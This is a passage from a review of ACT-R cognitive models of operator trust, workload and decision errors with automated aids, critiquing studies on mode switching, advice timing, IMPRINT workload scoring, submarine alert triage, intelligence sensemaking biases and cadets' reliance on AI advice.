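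Neither mode was reliable, because some steering commands failed to reach the vehicle and made it lag. The experimenters set each mode's capability at one of five levels from 30% to 70%, which gave 25 combinations. Each of the 63 participants did a 40-second run with every combination. People used the automatic mode more when it was more capable and when manual control was less capable. They switched modes most often when both were poor.

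The ACT-R model has 11 rules and plays the game through simulated eyes and hands. It finds the vehicle, finds the next corner of the line, and then steers, does nothing or changes mode. In automatic mode, a rule for leaving the automation alone competes with a rule for taking over. In the standard version, the model receives a reward of 10 whenever it sees the vehicle on the line and no reward when it sees the vehicle off the line. A cycle of three rules takes at least 150 milliseconds. After ten rewards, a rule's earlier utility has only about a tenth of its original weight, so the value the model places on the automatic mode can change within a few seconds.

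In this standard version, the rules for manual control fired less often than those for automatic control, because pressing keys takes time, and so had fewer chances to earn a reward. Morita and colleagues therefore made the reward grow with the time since the last one. While the vehicle is on the line, the reward is that time multiplied by the vehicle's top speed. Otherwise, it is the distance the vehicle has moved. Without this change, the model's use of the automatic mode did not vary with how good manual control was. One oddity of the new formula is that a vehicle moving quickly sideways off the line can earn as much as one on it.

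The standard version also switched out of a poorly performing mode without checking whether the other had performed better. To correct this, Morita and colleagues let the model switch only if the other mode's utility was at least as high as the current mode's. They treated the utility of the rule for staying in automatic mode as trust, and the utility of the matching manual rule as self-confidence. Each utility changes only while its mode is in use, so the unused mode's utility stays at its last value.

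The table gives *R*², which measures how closely the model's averages followed people's across the 25 combinations. A perfect match would be 1.

| Version of the model | Time on the line | Share of time on automatic | Number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACT-R | 0.792 | 0.462 | 0.433 |
| Reward over time only | 0.926 | 0.794 | 0.683 |
| Gate only | 0.907 | 0.618 | 0.612 |
| Both | 0.969 | 0.945 | 0.798 |

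With both additions, the typical error in the share of time on automatic fell from 21 percentage points to 7. Morita and colleagues left the learning rate at its default, which makes the result more convincing than if they had tuned it. But they tested the additions on the same 63 people whose behaviour they were trying to explain. They also matched group averages, which can hide differences between people who rarely switch and people who switch constantly.

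Even the best version changed modes more often than people did, with a typical error of six switches in a 40-second run. Morita and colleagues suggest adding emotions such as disappointment. Adding the threshold from Gao and Lee's theory may be simpler. The gate currently opens as soon as trust overtakes self-confidence or the reverse, however small the difference, and Gao and Lee's simulated operators also switched too often when the threshold was zero. Requiring a clear difference would probably reduce switching, but someone would need to run the model to check whether its other results still held.

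The gate also gives trust and self-confidence equal weight, whereas Maehigashi and colleagues found that people reacted unequally to changes in automatic and manual performance. The delays in manual control might produce such a difference in the model, but a good overall fit doesn't show that they do.

### Which military jobs are like this

Driving a ground vehicle or flying a drone by remote control most closely resembles the line-following task. The operator acts continuously, sees at once whether the vehicle is on course, and can take over at any moment. Real steering is smoother than tapping two keys, so Morita and colleagues propose borrowing the method Salvucci used for cars in *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture*.

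Air defence resembles the task in its pace, but less in its feedback. An officer may have seconds to accept or override an automatic identification, but the display does not keep confirming, every fraction of a second, that the identification is right. An aircraft labelled hostile might turn away, and the officer would still learn little about whether the label was correct. Utility learning could still describe what officers learn in a simulator that scores each decision, and they would bring those utilities on watch. It is a less plausible account of what they learn while on watch.

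Planning and intelligence work are very different from the task. A planner may use an aid a few times a day on problems that have little in common, and the outcome may depend on the enemy, the weather and other people's decisions. ACT-R's learning equation also fails over long delays, because it subtracts the elapsed seconds from the reward. If an analyst's report earned a reward of 10 when someone confirmed it a day later, the equation would turn that reward into a penalty of 86,390. The analyst in the ship incident could have formed an expectation of the chatbot from remembered cases, but is unlikely to have formed one from rewards that arrived within seconds.

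### When the advice arrives

Unlike the automation in line-following, which is always available, a decision aid gives its advice at a particular moment, and the timing may affect whether people follow it. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, in which 17 people watched a dim landscape in virtual reality as if from a drone. A marker appeared over each object, and they had 2.5 seconds to judge whether the object was a target. One of two AIs coloured the marker red for a target and blue for anything else. The first did so immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the second took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

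| AI | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, 78% reliable | 87.1% | 50.2% |
| Slow, 90% reliable | 90.3% | 61.1% |

Wrong advice did more harm when it came immediately. Baker and colleagues attribute this to "blind compliance" with the fast AI, and argue that the delay let people form their own view first. Reliability alone would be expected to have the opposite effect, since people had more reason to follow the slow AI, which was right 90% of the time. But speed and reliability varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The slow AI also gave wrong advice on only about 15 of each person's 150 trials, and people may have answered some of those before the colour appeared. The paper also describes the blocks inconsistently, as differing in the AI in one place and in workload in another.

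Making an aid slower doesn't necessarily make the team better. Combining the figures in the table gives an overall accuracy of about 79% with the fast AI and 87% with the slow one. People did about as well as the fast AI would have done alone, and slightly worse than the slow AI would have.

People can resist immediate advice if they have time and a reason to. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues asked 24 students and members of the public to judge whether pairs of aircraft on a radar-like display would come too close to each other. The team chose this task partly because it resembles controlling unmanned vehicles and watching ships. Participants had up to 8 seconds to decide, and an aid that was right 90% of the time displayed its advice throughout those seconds. They were 94% accurate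 when the advice was right and 73% accurate when it was wrong, compared with about 89% without advice.

Strickland and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence for each answer builds up until the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. The advice mainly slowed the build-up for the answer it opposed and did little to speed the build-up for the answer it favoured. Participants therefore still needed evidence from the aircraft before they could respond. They had a strong incentive to look, because the penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times the penalty for rejecting right advice. Baker's participants had less time and, as far as the paper describes, no such penalty.

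Time pressure had a smaller effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, where it raised the average weight participants gave to the AI's advice from 0.48 to 0.54. Participants who were more confident in their own judgement relied on the AI's advice slightly less, as Gao and Lee's theory would predict, but this result was only borderline statistically significant.

An ACT-R model could explain Baker's result without a new mechanism. If the colour appears first, a rule for accepting it can fire before the visual module has identified the object. If the colour appears later, a rule based on the object itself may already have fired. The model would predict that wrong advice does less harm as the delay grows, and that the harm levels off once people have had time to identify the object. An experimenter could test this by varying the delay while keeping the AI's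 reliability the same.

### Choosing between recalled cases and learned utility

When Blaha and colleagues presented their memory model at a conference in 2020, Morita asked what advantage recalled cases had over methods such as reinforcement learning, which includes utility learning. One advantage is that memories hold details. In COBALT, each memory included the data's age, so the simulated person could expect the aid to succeed with fresh data and fail with old data. A utility belongs to a rule and covers every situation in which that rule applies, so to get the same behaviour the modeller would have to write separate rules for fresh and old data and decide in advance where to divide them. Line-following does not need such distinctions, because what matters is how well each mode has been steering.

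Utilities suit work in which the same choice recurs every few seconds and its result appears almost at once. They also require someone to define success. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) notes that writing reward rules is convenient but becomes a problem in new tasks, which may need new rules. A modeller can store the outcome of an unfamiliar case as a memory without deciding how many points it was worth, but must still decide whether it counts as a success or a failure.

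Many jobs require both mechanisms, which ACT-R can run in the same model. A drone operator might take over from the autopilot because of learned utilities, then recall past flights when deciding whether to use it on the next one. Zuniga and colleagues suggest that people may form explicit memories of their trust in an alarm only afterwards, particularly if someone asks about it. If so, a questionnaire and a record of key presses could give different results after a break, because memories of a failure fade while utilities stay the same until the next reward.

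## Predicting workload

The people in COBALT only had to search for red circles. An officer on watch may have to judge an aid's alert while listening to the radio and tracking several ships, and whether the officer checks the alert depends partly on how much attention the other tasks leave. Designers want to estimate this before the equipment exists, and they can do so in two ways. With a task-network tool, an analyst scores how demanding each step of the job is, and the software adds up the scores of steps that overlap. With a cognitive architecture, a simulated officer does the job while the program records how long each module is busy.

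Researchers usually check these estimates against the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Mitchell (2000), in *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools*, warns that people can report a high workload before their performance suffers, because they find ways to cope. A model that predicts people's ratings well may therefore not predict their mistakes.

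### Adding up demand scores

The US Army's main task-network tool is IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool), which was developed from Army software of the 1980s. Its developers relied on multiple resource theory, in which people have several limited pools of capacity, such as one for seeing and one for hearing. Two tasks interfere more when they use the same pool, so an officer can watch a screen while listening to the radio more easily than read two screens at once.

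Hunn and Heuckeroth (2006), in *A Shadow Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT)*, modelled the crew of the Shadow, an Army drone. They took the steps of the job from the operator's manual and gave questionnaires to 14 soldiers who had just returned from Iraq and two civilian instructors. Each step has a score from 0 to 7 on each of four scales: visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (using the hands or voice). For example, reading scores 5.9 on the visual scale, and pressing a button scores 2.2 on the psychomotor scale.

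The table below applies these scores to an invented example. An officer listens to a four-second radio message. One second into the message, an alert appears, which the officer takes one second to read and half a second to accept. The scores come from the published scales, but an analyst has to choose which entry fits each action. Here, following the message counts as "encoding/decoding, recall" (5.3), reading the alert as "sign/signal recognition" (3.7) and choosing the key to accept it as "alternative selection" (1.2).

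| Seconds | What the officer does | Seeing | Hearing | Thinking | Acting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Listens | 0 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0 | 10.2 |
| 1 to 2 | Listens and reads the alert | 5.9 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0 | 19.8 |
| 2 to 2.5 | Listens and presses the key | 0 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| 2.5 to 4 | Listens | 0 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0 | 10.2 |

The workload scores peak in the second when the officer is reading and listening at once, and much of the peak score comes from thinking. A designer might respond by delaying the alert until the message ends.

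Deciding how much workload is too much is harder. Hunn and Heuckeroth counted workload as high if any one scale reached 7 or the aggregate of all four exceeded 7. If the aggregate is a plain sum, the officer in the example has a high workload while only listening to the radio. A threshold this low would classify much of an ordinary watch as high workload, so the scores are more useful for comparing two designs than for deciding whether either is acceptable. Hunn and Heuckeroth did not formally validate their model.

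The method has lasted partly because it is quick and needs no theory of how people think. Dye used IMPRINT to model the work of network analysts in an Air Force network warfare squadron. In 2026, Aygun and Scheutz still recommended the four scales as a structured way to break workload down moment by moment.

In its basic form, though, the method does not model how workload affects the officer's behaviour. The officer in the example reads the alert in one second whether or not the radio is on. Mitchell describes a more advanced option, in which the analyst specifies what overloaded crew members do, such as passing a task to a less busy colleague. To do this, the analyst has to know in advance how people cope with overload, which is often what the designer wanted to find out.

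### Counting busy modules

ACT-R has no built-in measure of workload, as Jo, Myung and Yoon (2012), in *Quantitative prediction of mental workload with the ACT-R cognitive architecture*, point out, but it does record when each module is working. They proposed calculating workload from those times. Lim, Myung and Hong (2012), in *Prediction of Driver's Cognitive Workload using Cognitive Architecture*, applied the method to driving and set out its assumptions. Workload rises with the time that modules are active, some modules contribute more than others, and conflicts or errors within a module add to it. Leaving out the term for conflicts and errors, the formula is:

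workload = *W*₁ × *t*₁ + *W*₂ × *t*₂ + …

Here *t* is the number of seconds a module is busy and *W* is its weight. The modules for vision, hearing, speech and hand movement have a weight of 1. The production rules and the goal module have a weight of 2, and the modules that retrieve memories and hold intermediate results have a weight of 4. The modellers chose these weights, but ACT-R does not require them.

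The next table applies the formula to the same officer and radio message. The busy times are again invented, but a working ACT-R model would generate them. The alert needs four rules, as in the simplest model of accepting an alert.

| Modules | Weight | Seconds busy, radio only | Seconds busy, radio and alert | Workload, radio only | Workload, radio and alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
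| Vision and hands | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Rules and goal | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Memory | 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Total | | | | 4.8 | 7.1 |

Averaged over the four seconds, the workload rises from 1.2 to about 1.8. More than half of the increase comes from 0.3 seconds of remembering an earlier alert. The architecture also predicts that if the radio message and the alert both require a memory at the same moment, one has to wait, so the officer may press the key late or lose part of the message. IMPRINT's score of 9.0 for thinking indicates a problem at that moment but not which of these would happen.

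Jo and colleagues tested the method on memorising, menu selection and tasks that combined looking with hand movements, and found that its predictions correlated highly with people's average NASA-TLX ratings. Lim and colleagues asked 15 students with driving licences to use an in-car menu in five ways while driving a simulator on straight and curved roads. Across the ten conditions, the predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in average ratings.

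This is a close fit, but most of it comes from how long the tasks took. In the figures that Lim and colleagues published, the model's predicted times alone account for about 69% of the variation in the ratings. Predicted time accounts for slightly more of the variation than the workload formula does among the five tasks on straight roads (99% against 95%), and slightly less on curved roads (95% against 98%). The formula mainly adds some allowance for the same menu being harder to use on a bend, but it can still greatly underestimate workload there. For the quickest menu task on curved roads, it predicted a workload of 19.4, and people's average rating was 37.6.

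A single total also does not show what kind of load a person is under. *Predicting task-related properties of mental workload with ACT-R cognitive architecture* (Park and Myung, 2013) used module times to predict the ratings for mental, physical and time demand separately, and again found high correlations. Effort and frustration are harder to predict because no module corresponds to them.

These tasks took seconds. *Cognitive Metrics Profiling of a Complex Task* (Stevens, Morris and colleagues, 2019) applied the formula to a task closer to military work. Ten employees at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base each carried out two simulated missions, each an hour long, in which they sent unmanned vehicles to patrol a base and respond to security problems. One mission had many more tasks than the other.

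| | Quieter mission | Busier mission |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 94% | 84% |
| Model's accuracy | 98% | 90% |
| People's workload rating (NASA-TLX) | 20.6 | 53.3 |
| Model's average workload | 1.59 | 2.30 |

The model correctly predicted the direction of both changes and roughly predicted the drop in accuracy. However, two missions are too few to show whether predicted workload rises in the right proportion, and almost any sensible measure would rank a busy hour above a quiet one. Stevens and colleagues also left out eight complex tasks because they were difficult to model, and these may have been among the most demanding. The team also recorded brain activity and heartbeats, but only one of nine measures, an index of engagement based on brain waves, rose reliably with both the workload the model predicted and the number of tasks.

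### A mock intelligence job

The Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) is a standard laboratory test of pilots' workload in which people do several cockpit-like tasks at once. Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory and Parallax Advanced Research adapted it to intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* (Stevens, Fisher and Frame, 2023) describes the resulting ISR-MATB and an ACT-R model that performs it.

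The task has four parts. First, a target appears after a wait of up to 10 seconds, and the person responds as quickly as possible. The target is a coloured letter, such as a black Q. The person then looks for it among other coloured letters, and listens for someone saying "black Q" on several noisy radio channels. Finally, the person makes a decision based on whether the two searches agreed and on a cue showing how reliable the information is.

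The model does the visual search, the radio check and the decision in order. Its vision is less sharp away from where it is looking, and it stops searching when nothing stands out enough. It checks the radio channels one at a time. To make the decision, it tries to recall the right rule and guesses if it cannot.

By the time of the paper, eight people had done the job for half an hour in an easy version and half an hour in a difficult one with harder searches. Stevens and colleagues do not describe them as analysts. The model correctly ranked the four parts of the job by both speed and accuracy, and it was slower in the difficult version, as people were. The modellers made the decision rules harder to recall than the key presses because they expected people to find them harder to learn, so the model's poor accuracy on decisions is unsurprising. The model was less accurate in the difficult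 version at listening and deciding, whereas the difference in people's accuracy was not statistically significant.

The model's workload predictions had even less support. Its average workload rose from 0.87 in the easy version to 1.06 in the difficult one, but people's NASA-TLX ratings hardly differed. Stevens and colleagues say the ratings were slightly higher for the difficult version, but the averages they print are higher for the easy one (60.1 versus 59.0). They say they may have to revise how much each module contributes if more data still show no difference.

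They built the model to predict whether removing one task would help someone who is doing badly, and whether someone who is doing well could take on another without getting worse. These predictions would guide an autonomous manager, which is software that moves tasks between members of a team. A graph of the model's workload over time suggests where to intervene. The visual search and the decision cause the sharpest peaks, while making the listening task harder adds the longest stretch of extra load. Taking over the listening should therefore reduce the total workload most, and helping with the search or the decision should lower the peaks.

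The experiment did not test this advice, because everyone did all four parts throughout. Stevens and colleagues also fitted the model to the group's averages, so it cannot yet predict how a given person would perform. To find out, they would need to fit it to one person's results, predict that person's performance without the listening task, and then remove the task to check the prediction.

Removing the task of searching the radio channels would not be simple either, because the final decision depends on what the analyst hears. Someone or something else would have to supply that information. If a decision aid did, the analyst would no longer have to search the channels but would have to judge whether to believe the aid.

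### When an aid takes over part of the work

An ACT-R model has reproduced the way an accurate aid reduces workload. In *A Theory-Based Model of Cognitive Workload and Its Applications* (2001), Lebiere modelled people directing simulated air traffic, using data from a contest between cognitive architectures. The aid changed the colour of aircraft that needed attention according to the action required, whereas people without it had to identify those aircraft by reading scrolling messages.

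Lebiere defined workload as the share of time the model spent on demanding goals, scaled to match the rating scale. When one such goal interrupted another, the time counted twice. The model's workload, like people's ratings, was much lower with the colours. It was lower with the colours at the fastest pace than without them at the slowest, and a faster pace raised workload more when people had to read the messages. But the colours marked what needed doing, so neither the people nor the model had any reason to check them.

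Military pilots got no such relief from a less dependable aid, possibly because they were checking it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty aviators on the Army's version of the MATB. The aviators could hand any of its four tasks to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Using the automation for an extra 10% of the time raised their task score by about one point but did not lower their workload ratings. With 17 people, the study could have missed a small reduction. The aviators may also have turned the attention they saved to the other tasks.

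Watching for an aid's errors is also work, and Wang and Pinto cite research showing that people find it demanding to stay vigilant for long periods. A model based on module times can represent both the work an aid saves and the work of checking it, provided that the modeller includes the rules for checking. In the radio example, the alert added 2.3 to the officer's workload. If the aid had saved the officer a visual search worth 2.0, the officer would have been slightly busier with the aid than without it.

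A bigger problem can appear when the aid stops helping. When a person takes a task back from failed automation, researchers call it a return to manual control. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, with 204 students who directed simulated air traffic for an hour and a half. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the others, it only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to work out which pairs would come too close. Both kinds of automation missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

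The students whose automation normally resolved conflicts took about 12 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed, though they caught about as many as the other students did. Their workload ratings were slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. A designer who chose between the two systems on predicted workload alone might therefore pick the one that makes people slower to step in.

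Every three minutes, the students also rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues used these ratings to predict how the students would cope with the next failure. For each point a student's workload rating rose above their own average, the odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Higher fatigue was also associated with missing more conflicts.

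These predictions come from a regression, a statistical model that does not perform the task, and may not hold elsewhere. An earlier study by the same group used the automation that resolved conflicts and found that workload made no difference. But studies have consistently found that people who do less of the task themselves are slower to take it back.

A cognitive architecture could explain that delay. A simulated controller who has left the automation to find conflicts has not compared the aircraft's paths, and has to begin doing so when the automation misses a conflict. A controller who has been judging highlighted pairs is already looking at paths and altitudes. Utility learning could widen the gap between them, because a rule for scanning the map would rarely earn a reward if the automation usually found conflicts first. But neither of the Air Force models includes an aid that fails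 or disappears, and the explanation remains untested.

Another obstacle is that a failed aid causes a sudden jump in workload, and how people perform after a jump depends on what they were doing before it. *Effective Connectivity Based ACT-R Modeling of Workload Transition in Multitasking*, Kim's 2019 dissertation, found such after-effects using the Air Force version of the MATB. People whose workload went up and down in cycles did better than others. An ACT-R model fitted their behaviour better with retuned memory settings, which Kim chose partly from recordings of brain activity, than with default settings. The module-time formula does not account for these after-effects, because it gives the same total for the same ten seconds of activity whether the previous hour was quiet or frantic.

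### Load and the updating of trust

A busy officer may also learn differently from an aid's successes and failures. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration*, published in *Human Factors* in August 2026, examined whether mental load changes only some of the ways people update their trust from one trial to the next. According to its subtitle, the study found evidence for such "selective pathway effects".

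If load disrupts only part of learning, a modeller cannot represent it by slowing all learning. The existing trust models would need a way to specify which part is disrupted. The memory model that Blaha and colleagues tested has no term for load, but a second task could still affect trust indirectly. If a simulated officer turns to the radio and misses the aid's error, no memory of the error is stored, and trust stays too high.

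ACT-R's utility learning makes a different prediction: a busy officer should come to value the aid less, because delay reduces the reward a rule receives. In the earlier example, a reward that came after half a second raised a rule's utility from 5 to 5.9. If the rule is for accepting advice and a radio call delays the officer by three more seconds, the utility rises only to 5.3. A failure, which earns no reward, lowers the utility to 3.3 with the radio call and 3.9 without it. Interruptions while checking the advice or working by hand would lower the value of those options too. None of the modelling studies of trust described so far varied a second task to test this prediction.

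Workload can change how much people rely on an aid without changing how much they trust it. In the study of Army aviators, trust questionnaires did not predict who used the automation, but people were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when their workload was higher. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) explain in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* that the Army's test software can issue these prompts when a person's performance on a task falls below a set level. An aviator who is struggling and accepts help may be making a good decision, so the result does not show that overloaded officers do whatever an aid suggests.

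The students in the air traffic study were more likely to catch a missed conflict when they trusted the automation more than usual. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the students' trust may have risen as they learned to predict what the automation would miss. But in their earlier study, higher trust made people slower to step in, so modellers do not yet have a settled result to reproduce.

### Deciding what a busy operator should see

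If a heavy workload weakens an officer's checking, a system could send the officer fewer things to check at busy times. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for cyber defence on a submarine. In the paper's scenario, a fire control technician's main work is tracking contacts and planning the use of weapons, but the technician also watches a display of security alerts from nearly a thousand devices. Most alerts are harmless, and some will never clear, so the technician learns to ignore the display. An AI system investigates each alert and writes out its reasoning, but the technician cannot read it all.

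The proposed software estimates the technician's load without sensors on the body. It uses data that the submarine already records, according to rules such as these:

| What the submarine records | Estimated load |
|---|---|
| A torpedo in the water, or a person overboard | High |
| Periscope depth, or travelling on the surface | High |
| More than 15 tracked contacts | High |
| Three or more manoeuvres in the past hour | High |
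| Running deep | Low |
| Training displays in use | Low |

When the technician's workload is high, the software handles more low-value alerts by itself and shows the technician single steps of the AI's reasoning instead of the whole chain. When outside communications are active and an attack is more likely, it passes more alerts to the technician. It can send an ambiguous alert to specialists on shore if the submarine can communicate.

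Conklin and colleagues recognise that a technician who sees fewer alerts may start to approve the rest without thinking. They therefore propose recording everything the software handles alone and requiring the technician to review a sample regularly. None of this has been tested with operators. They present their central claim, that conditions on board predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis, and say the rules need calibrating.

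A simulated technician could help with the calibration. A modeller could run the simulation with 5, 10 and 15 contacts and see when the technician stops opening alerts. Technicians may skip an alert because they lack time or because checking has never turned up a problem, so the model would also have to learn from experience that most alerts are harmless. Sending fewer alerts during busy periods would help a technician who lacks time, but one who has learned to ignore alerts would still ignore them on a quiet watch.

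## Predicting errors

A technician who stops opening alerts will eventually miss a real one, and a model of workload can suggest when that becomes likely. But officers with time to spare also misjudge an aid's advice, believing too much or too little of it. A designer needs to know which error to expect, because a change that prevents one can cause another. For example, making an aid's warnings harder to dismiss would lead officers to reject fewer correct warnings but act on more false ones.

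The table lists four errors and one way each could arise in ACT-R. Automation bias covers both following wrong advice and missing what the aid did not flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting correct advice.

| Error | Example | How it could arise in ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | The officer accepts a "hostile" label on a fishing boat | Frequency: the aid has often been right, so its successes come to mind easily |
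| Rejecting right advice | The officer dismisses a correct warning | Recency: one fresh failure outweighs many older successes |
| Missing what the aid did not flag | The officer overlooks a mine that the software left unmarked | Lapse of attention: the eyes are on another task, or the rule for searching unmarked areas rarely fires |
| Misreading the evidence oneself | The officer takes an airliner for a fighter | Partial matching: a similar but wrong case comes to mind |

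These mechanisms can offset one another. With ACT-R's default settings, a remembered case that completely mismatches on one cue can compete with a fully matching case if it is about seven times more recent or has happened about three times as often. If an officer last saw an airliner more than a week ago but met a fighter yesterday, the officer may therefore recall the fighter on seeing another airliner.

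The same error can also have several causes. The analyst in the ship incident followed wrong advice, perhaps because the chatbot had usually been right or because a war left no time to read the manifest. Reminding analysts of the chatbot's past failures might correct the expectations of those who trust it too much, but it would only give those short of time more to read.

### Bias in an intelligence task

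Before Christian Lebiere helped build the memory model of trust, he used ACT-R to explain how people misread intelligence. *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* (Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues, 2013) describes one model that performs six tasks on a map. The tasks come from a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and involve no AI aid.

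| Task | What the person does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Watches events by two groups appear on a map, then judges which group caused a new event |
| 2 | Does the same with four groups, and draws a circle around each group's area of activity |
| 3 | Does the same on a map of roads, judging distance along the roads |
| 4 | Makes an estimate from each group's centre of activity, then revises it after seeing the groups' territories |
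| 5 | Revises an estimate after each of four further pieces of intelligence, such as traffic or intercepted communications |
| 6 | Chooses three of those four pieces to see, and their order |

On each trial, the person estimates each group's likelihood as a percentage and then stakes resources on the answer. A handbook states how much each piece of intelligence should count. If intercepts pick up chatter from a group, for example, that group becomes seven times as likely as each of the others. Because the rules are exact, the researchers could calculate the ideal answer and treat any departure from it as bias.

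They measured the departure with a certainty score:

certainty = (*E*max − *E*) ÷ *E*max

*E* is the entropy of the person's percentages, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread, and *E*max is its highest possible value. Suppose four groups are equally likely until intercepts pick up chatter from one of them. The ideal answer is 70% for that group and 10% for each of the others, which scores 32%. Someone who answers 55% and 15% scores only 15%, which Lebiere and colleagues call anchoring because the person moved too little from the starting point. Someone who answers 85% and 5% scores 58%, which they call confirmation bias. But a person who gave 85% to the wrong group would also score 58%, so the score is closer to measuring overconfidence than a preference for evidence that supports one's own view.

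To revise an estimate, the model blends the remembered worked examples that best fit the problem instead of doing the arithmetic. Each example has a starting probability, a multiplier and a result. Blending is a kind of averaging, so it tends to pull high probabilities down, which produces anchoring. It can also push low ones up too far, which counts as confirmation bias.

Anchoring also comes from saving effort. Suppose again that four groups are equally likely, and that a satellite image makes two of them four times as likely as the other two. The ideal answer is 40% for each favoured group and 10% for each of the others. The model raises the favoured groups to about 40% but leaves the others at 25%, relying on the software to scale the total back to 100%. The result is about 31% and 19%, which is much too even.

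Representativeness here means judging a new event by its resemblance to a group's typical events while ignoring how active the group is. The model stores one centre of activity for each group and evaluates a new event by its distance from those centres. A group with 40 past events and a group with 10 each have one centre, so the difference in their activity doesn't affect the result.

Probability matching appears when people stake resources. If one group has a 70% chance of being responsible and the other three have 10% each, staking everything on the likeliest group earns 70 points out of 100 on average. Matching, or staking in proportion to the chances, earns 52. In the first three tasks, however, people had to stake everything on one group and sometimes earned nothing. The model stores those zeros in memory, so it hedges when later tasks allow it.

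Lebiere and colleagues say that they did not build these biases into the model. That is fair for blending's pull towards the average, which follows from how ACT-R retrieves memories. It is less convincing for representativeness, because they chose to have the model judge by one centre per group, which leads it to ignore the groups' activity. The role of recency is unclear, because they attribute some of the model's behaviour to the extra weight of recent events but list the decay rate as unused.

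The researchers compared 45 runs of the model with 45 employees of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Both the people and the model were far too uncertain in the early tasks. In Task 1 the ideal certainty averaged 51%, while people averaged 11% and the model 8%. In Task 5 the model predicted the direction of people's bias on 39 of 40 occasions. Across the tasks, it accounted for about 65% of the variation in certainty scores.

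The model failed on one detail. When the map showed each group's territory as a coloured region, the model tended to adjust its estimate too little, while people tended to adjust theirs too much. Lebiere and colleagues suggest that people trusted this evidence more because it was visually compelling. This matters for decision aids because many military aids also present their conclusions as coloured symbols on a map, and the model does not represent the persuasive effect of colour.

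A stricter test used new maps and 103 Penn State students who had taken courses in geospatial intelligence. The researchers had built the model before these data were available, and they did not change it for this test. The model still accounted for 59% of the variation in certainty scores, and it predicted anchoring in every block of the first three tasks. It was much worse at predicting on which trials the students' percentages would come close to the ideal. In Tasks 1, 4 and 5, it explained about 1% of that variation or less.

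The model predicted the students' winnings better, explaining 94% to 99% of the variation between trials in the last three tasks. But winnings depend heavily on whether the likeliest group turned out to be responsible. Anyone who backs the likeliest group will win and lose on much the same trials, so this result is weak evidence of how the students thought.

An officer can treat an aid's advice as one more piece of intelligence. Suppose an officer is 70% sure that a ship is hostile, and an aid that is right 80% of the time labels it harmless. The label should multiply the odds that the ship is harmless by four, which lowers the officer's confidence that it is hostile from 70% to 37%. An officer who anchors on the first estimate might move only to 55% and still judge the ship hostile, rejecting the aid's advice without distrusting the aid.

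### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides data that a model of future officers should be able to reproduce. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. The paper compares them with 702 civilians from nine countries who did the same task in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

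After five practice pictures, each person judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The first five of the ten showed enough detail to work out the answer, while the harder five could hide one of the features completely. After most answers, people received a recommendation. The screen described its source as an AI or a human analyst that had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. People could then keep their answer or change it.

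The main results come from the easier pictures with AI advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows understate how often people followed wrong advice and misrepresent how often they rejected right advice. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, which makes 1,180 trials. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those trials should have included it. The total of 516 therefore seems to cover every easier trial with AI advice. Only about half of those trials had wrong advice, so the cadets followed it in roughly 20 of 258 cases, or 8%. The same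 calculation gives 18% for civilians. These figures are very close to those in the last row, which Kahn and colleagues obtained by analysing only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

The figures for right advice are harder to interpret. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had right advice, the 229 "rejections" would make up 89% of them. Cadets are unlikely to have refused good advice so often. The coding is a more likely explanation, because it counted advice as followed only when a cadet switched to it. A cadet who answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected the advice.

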